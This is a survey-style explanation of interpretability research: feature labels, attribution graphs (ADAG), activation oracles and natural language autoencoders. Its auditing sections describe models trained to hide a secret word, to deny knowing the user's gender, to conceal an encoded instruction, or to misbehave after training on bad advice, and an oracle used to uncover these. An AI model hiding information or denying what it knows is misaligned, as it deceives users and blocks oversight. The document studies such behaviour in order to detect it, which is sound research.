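Researchers usually name a feature after the excerpts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response to Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, objects that this gives a false sense of security. For example, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" has nothing to do with the bridge. Bricken and colleagues had also found that their interpretations of features fitted strong activations better than weak ones. One reply is that strong activations affect the model most. When Anthropic held the bridge feature far above its usual maximum, Claude began to talk about the bridge and even said it was the bridge. This supports the name as a description of what a very strong activation does, but someone monitoring ordinary text will mostly see weak activations.

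Descriptions based on excerpts also cover what triggers a feature but not what it does. Readers can sometimes guess the effect from the trigger. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. Paulo and colleagues argue that other features are better described by their effects. Predicting when a feature deep in a capable model will fire may require reproducing most of the computation before it, while the words it promotes may form a simple list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that giving the explainer both kinds of evidence is a reasonable remedy that works for features as well as neurons.

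### The case for staying with neurons

An autoencoder takes a lot of training, and its reconstruction always leaves something out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with vectors rebuilt from 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from the layer. Neurons avoid both problems because they are the units the model computes with. Researchers can also follow them throughout a model's training without building anything new.

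Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated neurons for two reasons. Many used the layer's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together, instead of the activations themselves. They also used a noisy method to estimate which units matter. To compare units fairly, Arora and colleagues selected a small set of them in Llama 3.1 8B, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained.

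Using the activations instead of the output made the necessary sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. With a better selection method as well, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and the sets of neurons required were no larger than the sets of features.

This result is compatible with the higher description scores for features, because a few hundred neurons may be enough to control verb agreement even if most of them also respond to other things and are hard to describe. The main test covered only one grammatical rule. Neurons now look like a sensible place to start when tracing how a model produces an answer, though single features are still easier to describe than single neurons.

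### One component at a time

Features are better units than neurons, but the explainer still describes each feature separately. In the formula for x, the features simply add up. The next layer does not treat them separately, because whether each of its neurons fires depends on the combined contributions of many features.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features overlap at individual neurons in a small model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one set of features. At a typical neuron, the feature with the largest contribution supplied only 30% of the total. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron in one layer, the layer retained just 10% of its benefit to the model's predictions. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlap raised this to 63%, so features can be made more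 independent than ordinary training makes them.

Paulo and colleagues' autoencoders have up to about 60 features active on each token, and a reader who wants to understand the whole vector gets a separate description of each. For one randomly chosen sentence, which begins "I spoke with her, and she had this awesome opportunity", they list a random selection of the active features. The descriptions include feminine pronouns, a pronoun that starts a quotation, and verbs of necessity or opportunity. All three are plausible, but even a complete list would not show how the parts relate, such as who is speaking and whose opportunity it was.

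## Describing groups of units that act together

When the small model Gemma-2-2B is given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", its active features include one for Dallas, one for Texas and one that fires just before the name of a capital city. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), who published these feature labels in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found that the labels fit the excerpts well. But the labels don't show how the model gets to "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then produce the capital of Texas. It might also go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two names often occur together, in which case the Texas feature is active but irrelevant to the answer.

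The labels also don't show how features combine. Suppose a later neuron promotes "Austin" and adds up the Texas feature T and the capital-city feature C, each with a strength of 1:

activation = ReLU(T + C − b)

If b is 1.5, the activation is 0.5, and removing either feature brings it to zero. If b is 0.5, the activation is 1.5, and either feature alone keeps the neuron firing. If the neuron suppressed "Austin" instead of promoting it, the same two features would make the right answer less likely. The labels for T and C would be equally correct in all these cases, because the difference is in the weights between the units.

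### Which units influenced which

An attribution graph adds these connections for a single prompt. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, the nodes are the input tokens, the features active on each token and the most likely next tokens. A line between two nodes shows how much one contributed directly to the other:

contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

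The features come from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons instead of reconstructing its own input. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of the lines leading into it. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Extra nodes represent the transcoder's errors, so the graph matches the model's output exactly. The model may have produced that output in another way, however, so researchers check a graph by changing some features and observing the effects.

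Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Keeping only the most influential parts cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes remain. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combined nodes with similar roles by hand. In one graph, the model was completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, and all three features contributed to the same later features. Their labels would each mention "digital" but not the letter D.

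Which features belong in a group depends on the prompt. For example, a group for Michael Jordan included a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed. According to Patel and colleagues, annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

### How ADAG groups and describes neurons

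*ADAG*, short for Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs, is a system by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) that automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It uses ordinary neurons, which the same team had already found good enough for tracing how a model produces an answer. Its input is a set of related prompts, such as questions that each name a city and ask for the capital of its state.

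For each prompt, ADAG starts from the five most likely next tokens and works backwards through the model, keeping every neuron whose estimated contribution exceeds 0.5% of those tokens' combined score. It then computes an input profile for each neuron, which lists how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and an output profile, which lists how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate answer.

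These profiles replace the excerpts and promoted tokens used to describe single neurons. Those excerpts and tokens mostly show what happens near the token where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers.

To decide which neurons belong together, ADAG compares each pair on every prompt where both appear:

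similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of their input profiles and b is the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the formula gives 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get zero. ADAG averages these similarities over the prompts, and a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

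With 64 groups for the capital questions, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the candidate answers, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. The groups were still not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

ADAG then averages the profiles of each group's members and describes the two averages separately:

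- For what drives the group, Transluce's explainer and simulator do the same job as for single neurons, with each token's influence in place of the activation.
- For what the group contributes, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompts with a score from −10 to 10 for each candidate answer and describes what the group promotes or suppresses. It then has to predict the scores from the description alone.

ADAG scores both descriptions by the correlation between predicted and true values, and keeps the best of several attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short label, such as "Dallas Texas" or "not[southern capitals]", where "not" means the group suppresses those answers.

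### What the tests of ADAG found

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups formed by hand for the Dallas question. ADAG averaged 0.77 for describing what drives a group and 0.81 for describing what it contributes, while the expert averaged 0.78 and 0.65. ADAG had an advantage because it made 20 attempts and used the same score to choose among them. The score also covers the prompts that the explainer had read, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new text.

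The full descriptions can be much messier than the labels. For the "Dallas Texas" group, the input description lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of places, alongside "Dallas" and "Virginia Beach". The labels also vary between lists, and one group is called "small state names" in one and "Delaware Wyoming" in another.

Removing whole groups gives better evidence. Llama normally outputs "Austin" for the Dallas question with a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it outputs "Texas" at 93.4%. This supports the two-step account, because the model still produces the state but not its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" become much more likely. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raises "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected from its label. Most of the other groups have little effect when removed.

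In a more practical case, a prompt sometimes makes Llama give dangerous medical advice. The user is in a hurry, complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, and has five pills left over but can't remember which to take. Llama may recommend taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They then set a group's activations to zero or doubled them, and had Claude judge 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

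| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers, group removed | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The top two groups have large effects that fit their labels, although 21% of the answers were incoherent when the "pills safety redirect" group was removed. The bottom two groups have effects opposite to what their labels suggest. Removing the "safety deflection" group should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. One possible reason is that ADAG traced only the first token of the answer, while the intervention changed the neurons throughout. Arora and colleagues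 themselves think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly handles following instructions in general.

ADAG also found sensible groups for addition. For 18 + 24, they include one described as "sums near 42" and one for even sums, though the first is also active when the sum is around 140. Removing or doubling a single group never changed the model's top answer. Llama appears to add numbers by combining many rough rules, so describing each group correctly still doesn't explain how the groups together produce 42.

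### Other ways of forming groups

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method: they gave GPT-5 mini the labels of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them. It groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or drops groups. Sorting a small graph costs about five cents. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the unstated state or country, and suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely. It also found groups about rivers in a graph for "the highway begins to follow the North", which the model being studied completed with "Fork". The prompt doesn't mention water, so that model may have been planning ahead to the name of a river.

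Grouping features by their labels can't recover information that the labels leave out. On about 200 addition problems, this method produced 1,885 groups, and a judge model found that only 12 of them named a step in the arithmetic. Most named a surface detail, such as a particular digit. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a model still picked the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But features with similar labels will pass this test whether or not the group explains anything. ADAG's addition groups were more informative, probably because their profiles recorded which numbers drove each neuron, but the two studies used different models and units.

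*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a few variations of the prompt. One feature fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. In the variations it also fires on "the" and "as", but always shortly before "capital", so fixed rules name it "Say (capital)". The rules placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups.

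To test the groups, the researchers suppressed one state's features, amplified another's, and checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. Success in other subjects ranged from 19% for painters to 78% for fictional characters' authors. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, but the researchers ran a similar search for the controls.

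Other methods look for groups that recur across many prompts. Shilov and colleagues connect neurons that repeatedly appear in the same attribution graphs, then search the resulting network for tightly connected communities. They found thousands of communities this way, including the six neurons that promote a vowel after "an", and they test them by intervening on new prompts. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes a similar search for features that are repeatedly grouped together. These groups have a more general role than ADAG's, so their descriptions should hold for more kinds of text.

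Firing together is less reliable evidence of a shared function. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results from grouping transcoder features that fire together during translation. On some prompts, removing nearly all the most active features did not change the output, apparently in part because the transcoder had missed relevant information.

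Units can also belong together without having similar meanings. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sorts 1,536 features into groups by how strongly they influence the same neurons. This can pair an adjective with its context, whereas grouping by similar directions mostly finds near-duplicates. GPT-4o could pick the missing member of a group from five descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a group of neurons forms a single concept. Two features that respond to "red" are combinations of a "red" neuron, a "color" neuron and a few weaker ones for fragments such as "rid" and "ted". The combination is more specific than any of its neurons, so describing the neurons one at a time would miss the concept.

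Marin-Llobet and Ferrando group prompts instead of units. They link each prompt to those with the most similar feature activations, which separates languages better than standard clustering. They then look for features that are more active in one group of prompts than elsewhere. They use the whole pattern of activation to decide where to look, but their system still describes the features one at a time.

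### What carries over from single neurons

ADAG's input profiles have one number per token, just as activations do, so Transluce's explainer and simulator work on them without retraining. But these numbers are averages, and they measure influence rather than activation. A group has no single activation to simulate, because its neurons fire at different strengths and possibly on different tokens. A description can therefore fit the average well but be wrong about some of the neurons. Yes-or-no tests don't need a single number, since a judge only decides whether a text activates any neuron in the group. However, groups that explain very little can still score well on these tests, as the addition results show.

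Descriptions of effects on the output are easier to test with groups than with single units. Changing a single neuron rarely changes an answer, but changing ADAG's groups of 13 or 23 neurons changed most of the answers about the pills. Such tests need random groups for comparison. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer even more than the labelled ones did, but hardly ever produced the intended new answer. A fall in the original answer's probability is therefore weak evidence for a label, while a predictable change to a different answer is much stronger evidence.

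Descriptions of groups also have a narrower scope. The label "Dallas Texas" describes what some neurons do in questions about state capitals, but the same neurons may do something else in a recipe. Birardi and Paulo see this as an advantage because a polysemantic unit can have one clear role within a family of prompts. But someone has to choose those prompts, and may not think to include the ones that trigger the model's most worrying behaviour. Arora and colleagues mention training a language model to turn activations directly into text as an alternative that doesn't need a graph.

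## Models trained to answer questions about a whole activation vector

A verbalizer is a language model that writes about activation vectors. It receives a question in ordinary text, along with the vector, which is inserted where a word would normally go. This works because the verbalizer turns each word it reads into a list of numbers, and a vector copied from the target model's residual stream is the same kind of list.

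The description "names of months" is a general claim about how one neuron responds to any text. A verbalizer instead answers questions about a single activation vector, usually from one token at one layer, and can draw on everything active there. It doesn't need a collection of excerpts for each unit, so a researcher can ask about a vector as soon as the target model has computed it. But the answer doesn't apply to other texts, and simulation scoring can't test it because it doesn't predict activations elsewhere.

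### Readers that need no training

The first verbalizers for language models, in early 2024, were usually the target model itself without any extra training. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, started from the observation that a chat model can repeat or summarise a message, and replaced the message with a vector:

1. Run the target model on the source text and save the residual stream h at one token and one layer.
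2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message".
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at an early layer, overwrite the numbers at the placeholder with h.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual. Attention copies information from the placeholder to later tokens, and the model writes its answer.

The second prompt doesn't contain the source text, so the model can only learn about that text from h. It can still add things of its own. If h contains only "Mount Everest", the model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, simply because this is a likely way to continue. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the answer:

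relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A word the model would have written anyway scores about zero. In a test on text-based games, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object, given only the vector from the object's last mention. It chose correctly for roughly 60% to 80% of objects, depending on the layer. A probe (a small classifier that detects one property in a vector) trained on 100 examples did about as well.

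Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used the same insertion with other prompts. In one, three names with short descriptions come before the placeholder, so the model continues by describing whatever is in the vector. These are Vicuna 13B's descriptions of the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales":

| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
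| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), the first wife of Prince Charles |

The early descriptions cover only "Wales". By layer 6, attention has copied in enough of the earlier words for the model to identify the person.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether vectors contain facts. They put the vector for "States", from a text about the United States, in place of x in "The largest city in x", and checked whether the model wrote "New York City". Across 12 kinds of fact, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a probe on six and less accurate on one. For currencies, it scored 51% and the probe 18%. The comparison favours Patchscopes, which was marked correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for any choice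 of insertion layer, while the probe made one guess and often had very few training examples. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the vector contained it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may have held only the country, and that the model may have supplied the city while answering.

Activation vectors are also an unfamiliar input for models that haven't been trained to interpret them, since ordinary training never puts a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word. These models may then produce familiar word associations that have little to do with the vector.

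### Concepts of several tokens

Another way to avoid training a verbalizer is to rank possible concepts by how well they match the vector. Older tools called lenses do this for single tokens, much as VocabProj does for a neuron's output, but many concepts take more than one token. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, its activations should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". A lens finds only the token "black", ranked eighth, which could also be the start of "black coffee".

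Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend such lenses to concepts of more than one token in two steps. First, the model rereads the source text and completes each high-ranking token into a concept, for example "black" into "black hole". Second, the method puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the concept. The method compares this direction with the original vector and ranks the candidates together with single tokens, which puts "black hole" first in this example.

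Across 2,400 prompts of this kind and five models, one lens ranked the intended concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts, and a newer lens did so for 54.5%. A method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts did so for 21.7%, mainly because its list contained only a quarter of the intended concepts. The scoring was lenient, since a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of the middle layers. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, so most failures occur because the right concept is missing from the candidates.

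The candidates come partly from the source text, which might make the method look better than it is. But when the researchers changed only the vector and kept the same candidates, the ranking shifted towards the concept that fitted the new vector. They also replaced one concept's direction with another's inside the model. The answer that goes with the new concept then entered the model's top ten predictions in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions.

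The method can pick up things that the model's answer leaves out. Llama gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. The top concept was "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other. The output is still a list of phrases, though, and a researcher can't ask it a question.

### LatentQA: questions with known answers

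Training a verbalizer to answer questions requires examples with correct answers, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation vector. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) solved this by deciding in advance what the target model would process. A language model from OpenAI generated an instruction for the target model, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the instruction. The target model then processed the instruction, followed by a user's message, and generated a reply. Each training example combines the activations from this exchange with a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and its answer. The dataset has 16,732 examples.

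If the verbalizer were always given the instruction's activations, it could learn to recover the word "pirate" from the vector for "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore often supply only the activations on the user's message, or on the message and the reply. Attention has already copied some information from the instruction to these later tokens, and the verbalizer has to extract it from their activations.

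The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Activations from a middle layer (layer 15) replace the placeholders' vectors at the start of the copy, and training adjusts the copy's weights to make the known answer more probable, leaving the target model unchanged. This training addresses the problem that activations are unfamiliar input to a model that hasn't been trained to read them. The verbalizer may still not generalise well to activations unlike those in its training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as a limitation.

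### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to build a verbalizer that could answer almost any question. An activation oracle is also a copy of the target model. On the open models, training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the copy's original weights unchanged. The oracle's prompt includes the layer the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation vector, and the question.

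The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the program then adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer, and differences between two vectors, without special adjustments. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as Pan and colleagues had, but when they did this after the second layer, the vectors grew 100,000-fold during training.

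One test uses versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that play the game Taboo. Each has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. To find the word, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher gives the suspect model a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model doesn't reveal the word.
2. The program saves the residual stream halfway through the network, at the marker that opens the model's turn to speak. This is where the model prepares its reply.
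3. The oracle receives the prompt "Layer 21: ? What is the secret word in this text?"
4. After the oracle's second layer, the program scales the saved vector and adds it at the question mark that serves as the placeholder.
5. In the remaining layers, attention carries information from that position to the end of the prompt, and the oracle answers that the word is "tree".

The word "tree" doesn't appear in either prompt, so the oracle has to find it in the vector or guess.

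### What the oracles learn from

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind | Examples | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions from the LatentQA dataset |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, e.g. "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from |

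The text supplies the questions and answers for context prediction, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Most of the classification examples include only one vector, because an oracle given vectors for a whole passage could often reconstruct the text and answer from that, a shortcut known as text inversion. Training an oracle with 8 billion parameters takes only about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

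More varied data generally helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures in 12 combinations of model and test, and the full mixture scored highest in ten. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than one without it, and training on the full million examples did better still. Oracles trained only on the LatentQA questions already came close to the best earlier methods on the tests of hidden secrets, but their results were less stable. On one test, they scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second-best.

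The researchers also tried adding about 45,000 descriptions of sparse autoencoder features to the training data. The oracle became much better at describing features from their directions alone, but it was still no better than GPT-5 mini using the older method of reading excerpts. The effect on other tests was mixed, and the researchers left this data out.

### Four auditing tasks

In the main tests, an oracle has to find something that trainers have hidden in a model. In three of these tests, the model does not reveal the hidden information, and Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle with the best earlier methods for reading a model's internals.

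On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of these methods. It also did better at identifying the user's gender, which a model had learned to use but deny knowing. In the third task, the prompt contains a base64 instruction that the model follows but won't reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Simply getting the model to complete a sentence beginning "The secret is" worked better than either on this task.

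These comparisons are reasonably fair. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate prompts, while the earlier methods used procedures tuned by hand for each task. The oracles were also trained only on activations from the original models, not the secret-keeping ones.

The fourth task uses models trained partly on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, which can make a model misbehave well beyond those subjects. The program runs the original and altered models on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's. The oracle receives the difference and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent based on GPT-5 reads ten of the oracle's answers, prompts both models and guesses what the training was about.

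The agent scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means it found the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic, so the agent could hardly have scored higher on the others. The results are therefore evidence that oracles can find the subject of hidden training, but not that they can detect misalignment.

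Oracles also make many mistakes, and they usually answer even when uncertain because their training never rewards expressing uncertainty. In its summary of the work, Anthropic also warns that an oracle could report its own inferences as the target model's. For example, the target's activations may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and the oracle could infer it from the clues. An oracle also answers only the questions it is given, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal things nobody thought to ask about.

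### Better training, modest gains

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to make oracles less vague and less prone to invent details. They think the LatentQA questions partly cause these problems. The answers are correct about the instruction, but if the activations don't contain them, training teaches the oracle to guess.

They made new questions from the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations on that part should plausibly contain the answer. For example, an oracle might have to say what the model will try next.

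AObench, a set of 11 tests, measures progress. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. In another, the oracle predicts which answer the target would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted the target's reasoning. In others, the oracle has to detect that the target is about to backtrack, or recover the numbers in a sum. Guessing scores zero overall, and the original recipe scored 0.244. The table shows how each change on its own affected an oracle for Qwen3-8B.

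| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions instead of LatentQA's | +0.066 |
| Context prediction on the target's own outputs instead of web text | +0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | +0.025 |
| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | +0.05 |

They also doubled the strength of the injection:

h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This added little to the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. A possible reason is that language models tend to give all tokens similar weight, whereas here one placeholder may contain everything the oracle needs.

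With all the changes, the score reached 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal". They say the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use, because they follow instructions better and give more specific answers. The individual results support this view. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could match simple probes but never clearly beat them.

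Their experiments also suggest that a single vector often contains too little information to answer a question well. They asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. When the oracle was given only the last token's activation, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 20 tokens, it did about as well as Qwen3-8B did when given the full text and the same question. With 50, it scored 2.10, slightly better than Qwen3-8B. A model's behavior at one moment may depend on information spread over dozens of tokens, and much of that information is also in the text.

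Part of the oracles' unreliability comes from how people use them. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When asked whether a response was sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the response was sycophantic than when it wasn't (AUC 0.83). For open questions, it helps to ask several times and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time. Only about a fifth of cases had that much agreement.

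If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the open answers were too generic to check.

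By November 2026, researchers were using both the original design and newer ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the original recipe to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It compares the oracle's probabilities for the two words, and it poses the question with the words in both orders in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target, each at the matching layer of its own network, so that no layer has to process vectors from a different depth. Context prediction on web text still makes up 37.5% of its training examples. Bauer and colleagues expect the largest gains to come from replacing that task. Their preferred replacement is to train a verbalizer to write text from which a second model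 can rebuild the vector.

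## Autoencoders that pass an activation through text

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this keeps the training data narrow, so the oracle has to generalise far beyond that data to answer the questions that matter in practice. Training a more general verbalizer would require correct descriptions of arbitrary vectors, which nobody can write.

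In the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, a verbalizer model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. The closer the new vector is to the original, the better the description is taken to be, so nobody has to decide in advance what the description should contain.

Several people had this idea independently. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version as a research fellow there. In March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper, Chalnev published *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which also trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor together. Anthropic's researchers learned of it while writing their own paper. The two methods differ mainly in how training begins.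 *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chalnev's verbalizer was first trained on questions like those in LatentQA and on predicting nearby tokens, whereas Anthropic's was first trained on written summaries.

### From a vector to text and back

Both parts of an NLA begin as copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. A single round trip works like this:

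1. The target model processes a text, and the program saves the residual stream h at one token and one layer, l. In Anthropic's main NLAs this layer is two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The program scales h to a fixed length and puts it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The rest of the prompt asks for a description of the vector in four or five snippets of text.
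3. The verbalizer writes a description, z.
4. The reconstructor processes z inside a prompt that begins "Summary of the following text". It has only the first l layers of the original network, and its output is the residual stream at the last token of this prompt.
5. The program multiplies that output by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result, AR(z), is the reconstruction of h.

The reconstructor does not need the later layers because it has to produce a vector from layer l, not predict the next word. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that the reconstructor's residual stream at layer l represents a description it has just processed, while h represents the original text, so the two lie in different regions of the same space. The last step therefore needs the learned matrix and vector to move vectors from the first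 region to the second.

The length chosen in step 2 matters. An activation oracle scales the inserted vector to the length of the vector already there, but Anthropic makes the inserted vector much longer than the vector for an ordinary word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. As a rule of thumb, they use the 75th percentile of the lengths of the target's vectors at layer l. In informal trials, a learned adjustment worked slightly better than a fixed length.

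Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original vectors and their reconstructions:

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here E is the average over many activation vectors and their descriptions. The program first scales every h to length 1, so the NLA learns about the vector's direction but not its size.

The size of this loss is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how much the vectors differ from each other in the first place. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

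FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Suppose there are only two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the NLA reconstructs them as (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, or 0.24 on average. The FVE is 1 − 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.52.

The cosine similarities between these vectors and their reconstructions are 0.96 and 0.80, but always answering (0.5, 0.5), regardless of the descriptions, would already give 0.71. That constant answer has an FVE of zero. FVE measures only how close the vectors are, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

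### Why training starts with summaries

An unmodified copy of the target model is a poor verbalizer because activation vectors are unlike the inputs it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it writes nonsense, which gives the reconstructor nothing useful to learn from and makes training unstable.

They therefore begin with ordinary supervised training, called a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points, save the target's activation vector at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write about the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the vector, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from Claude's text.

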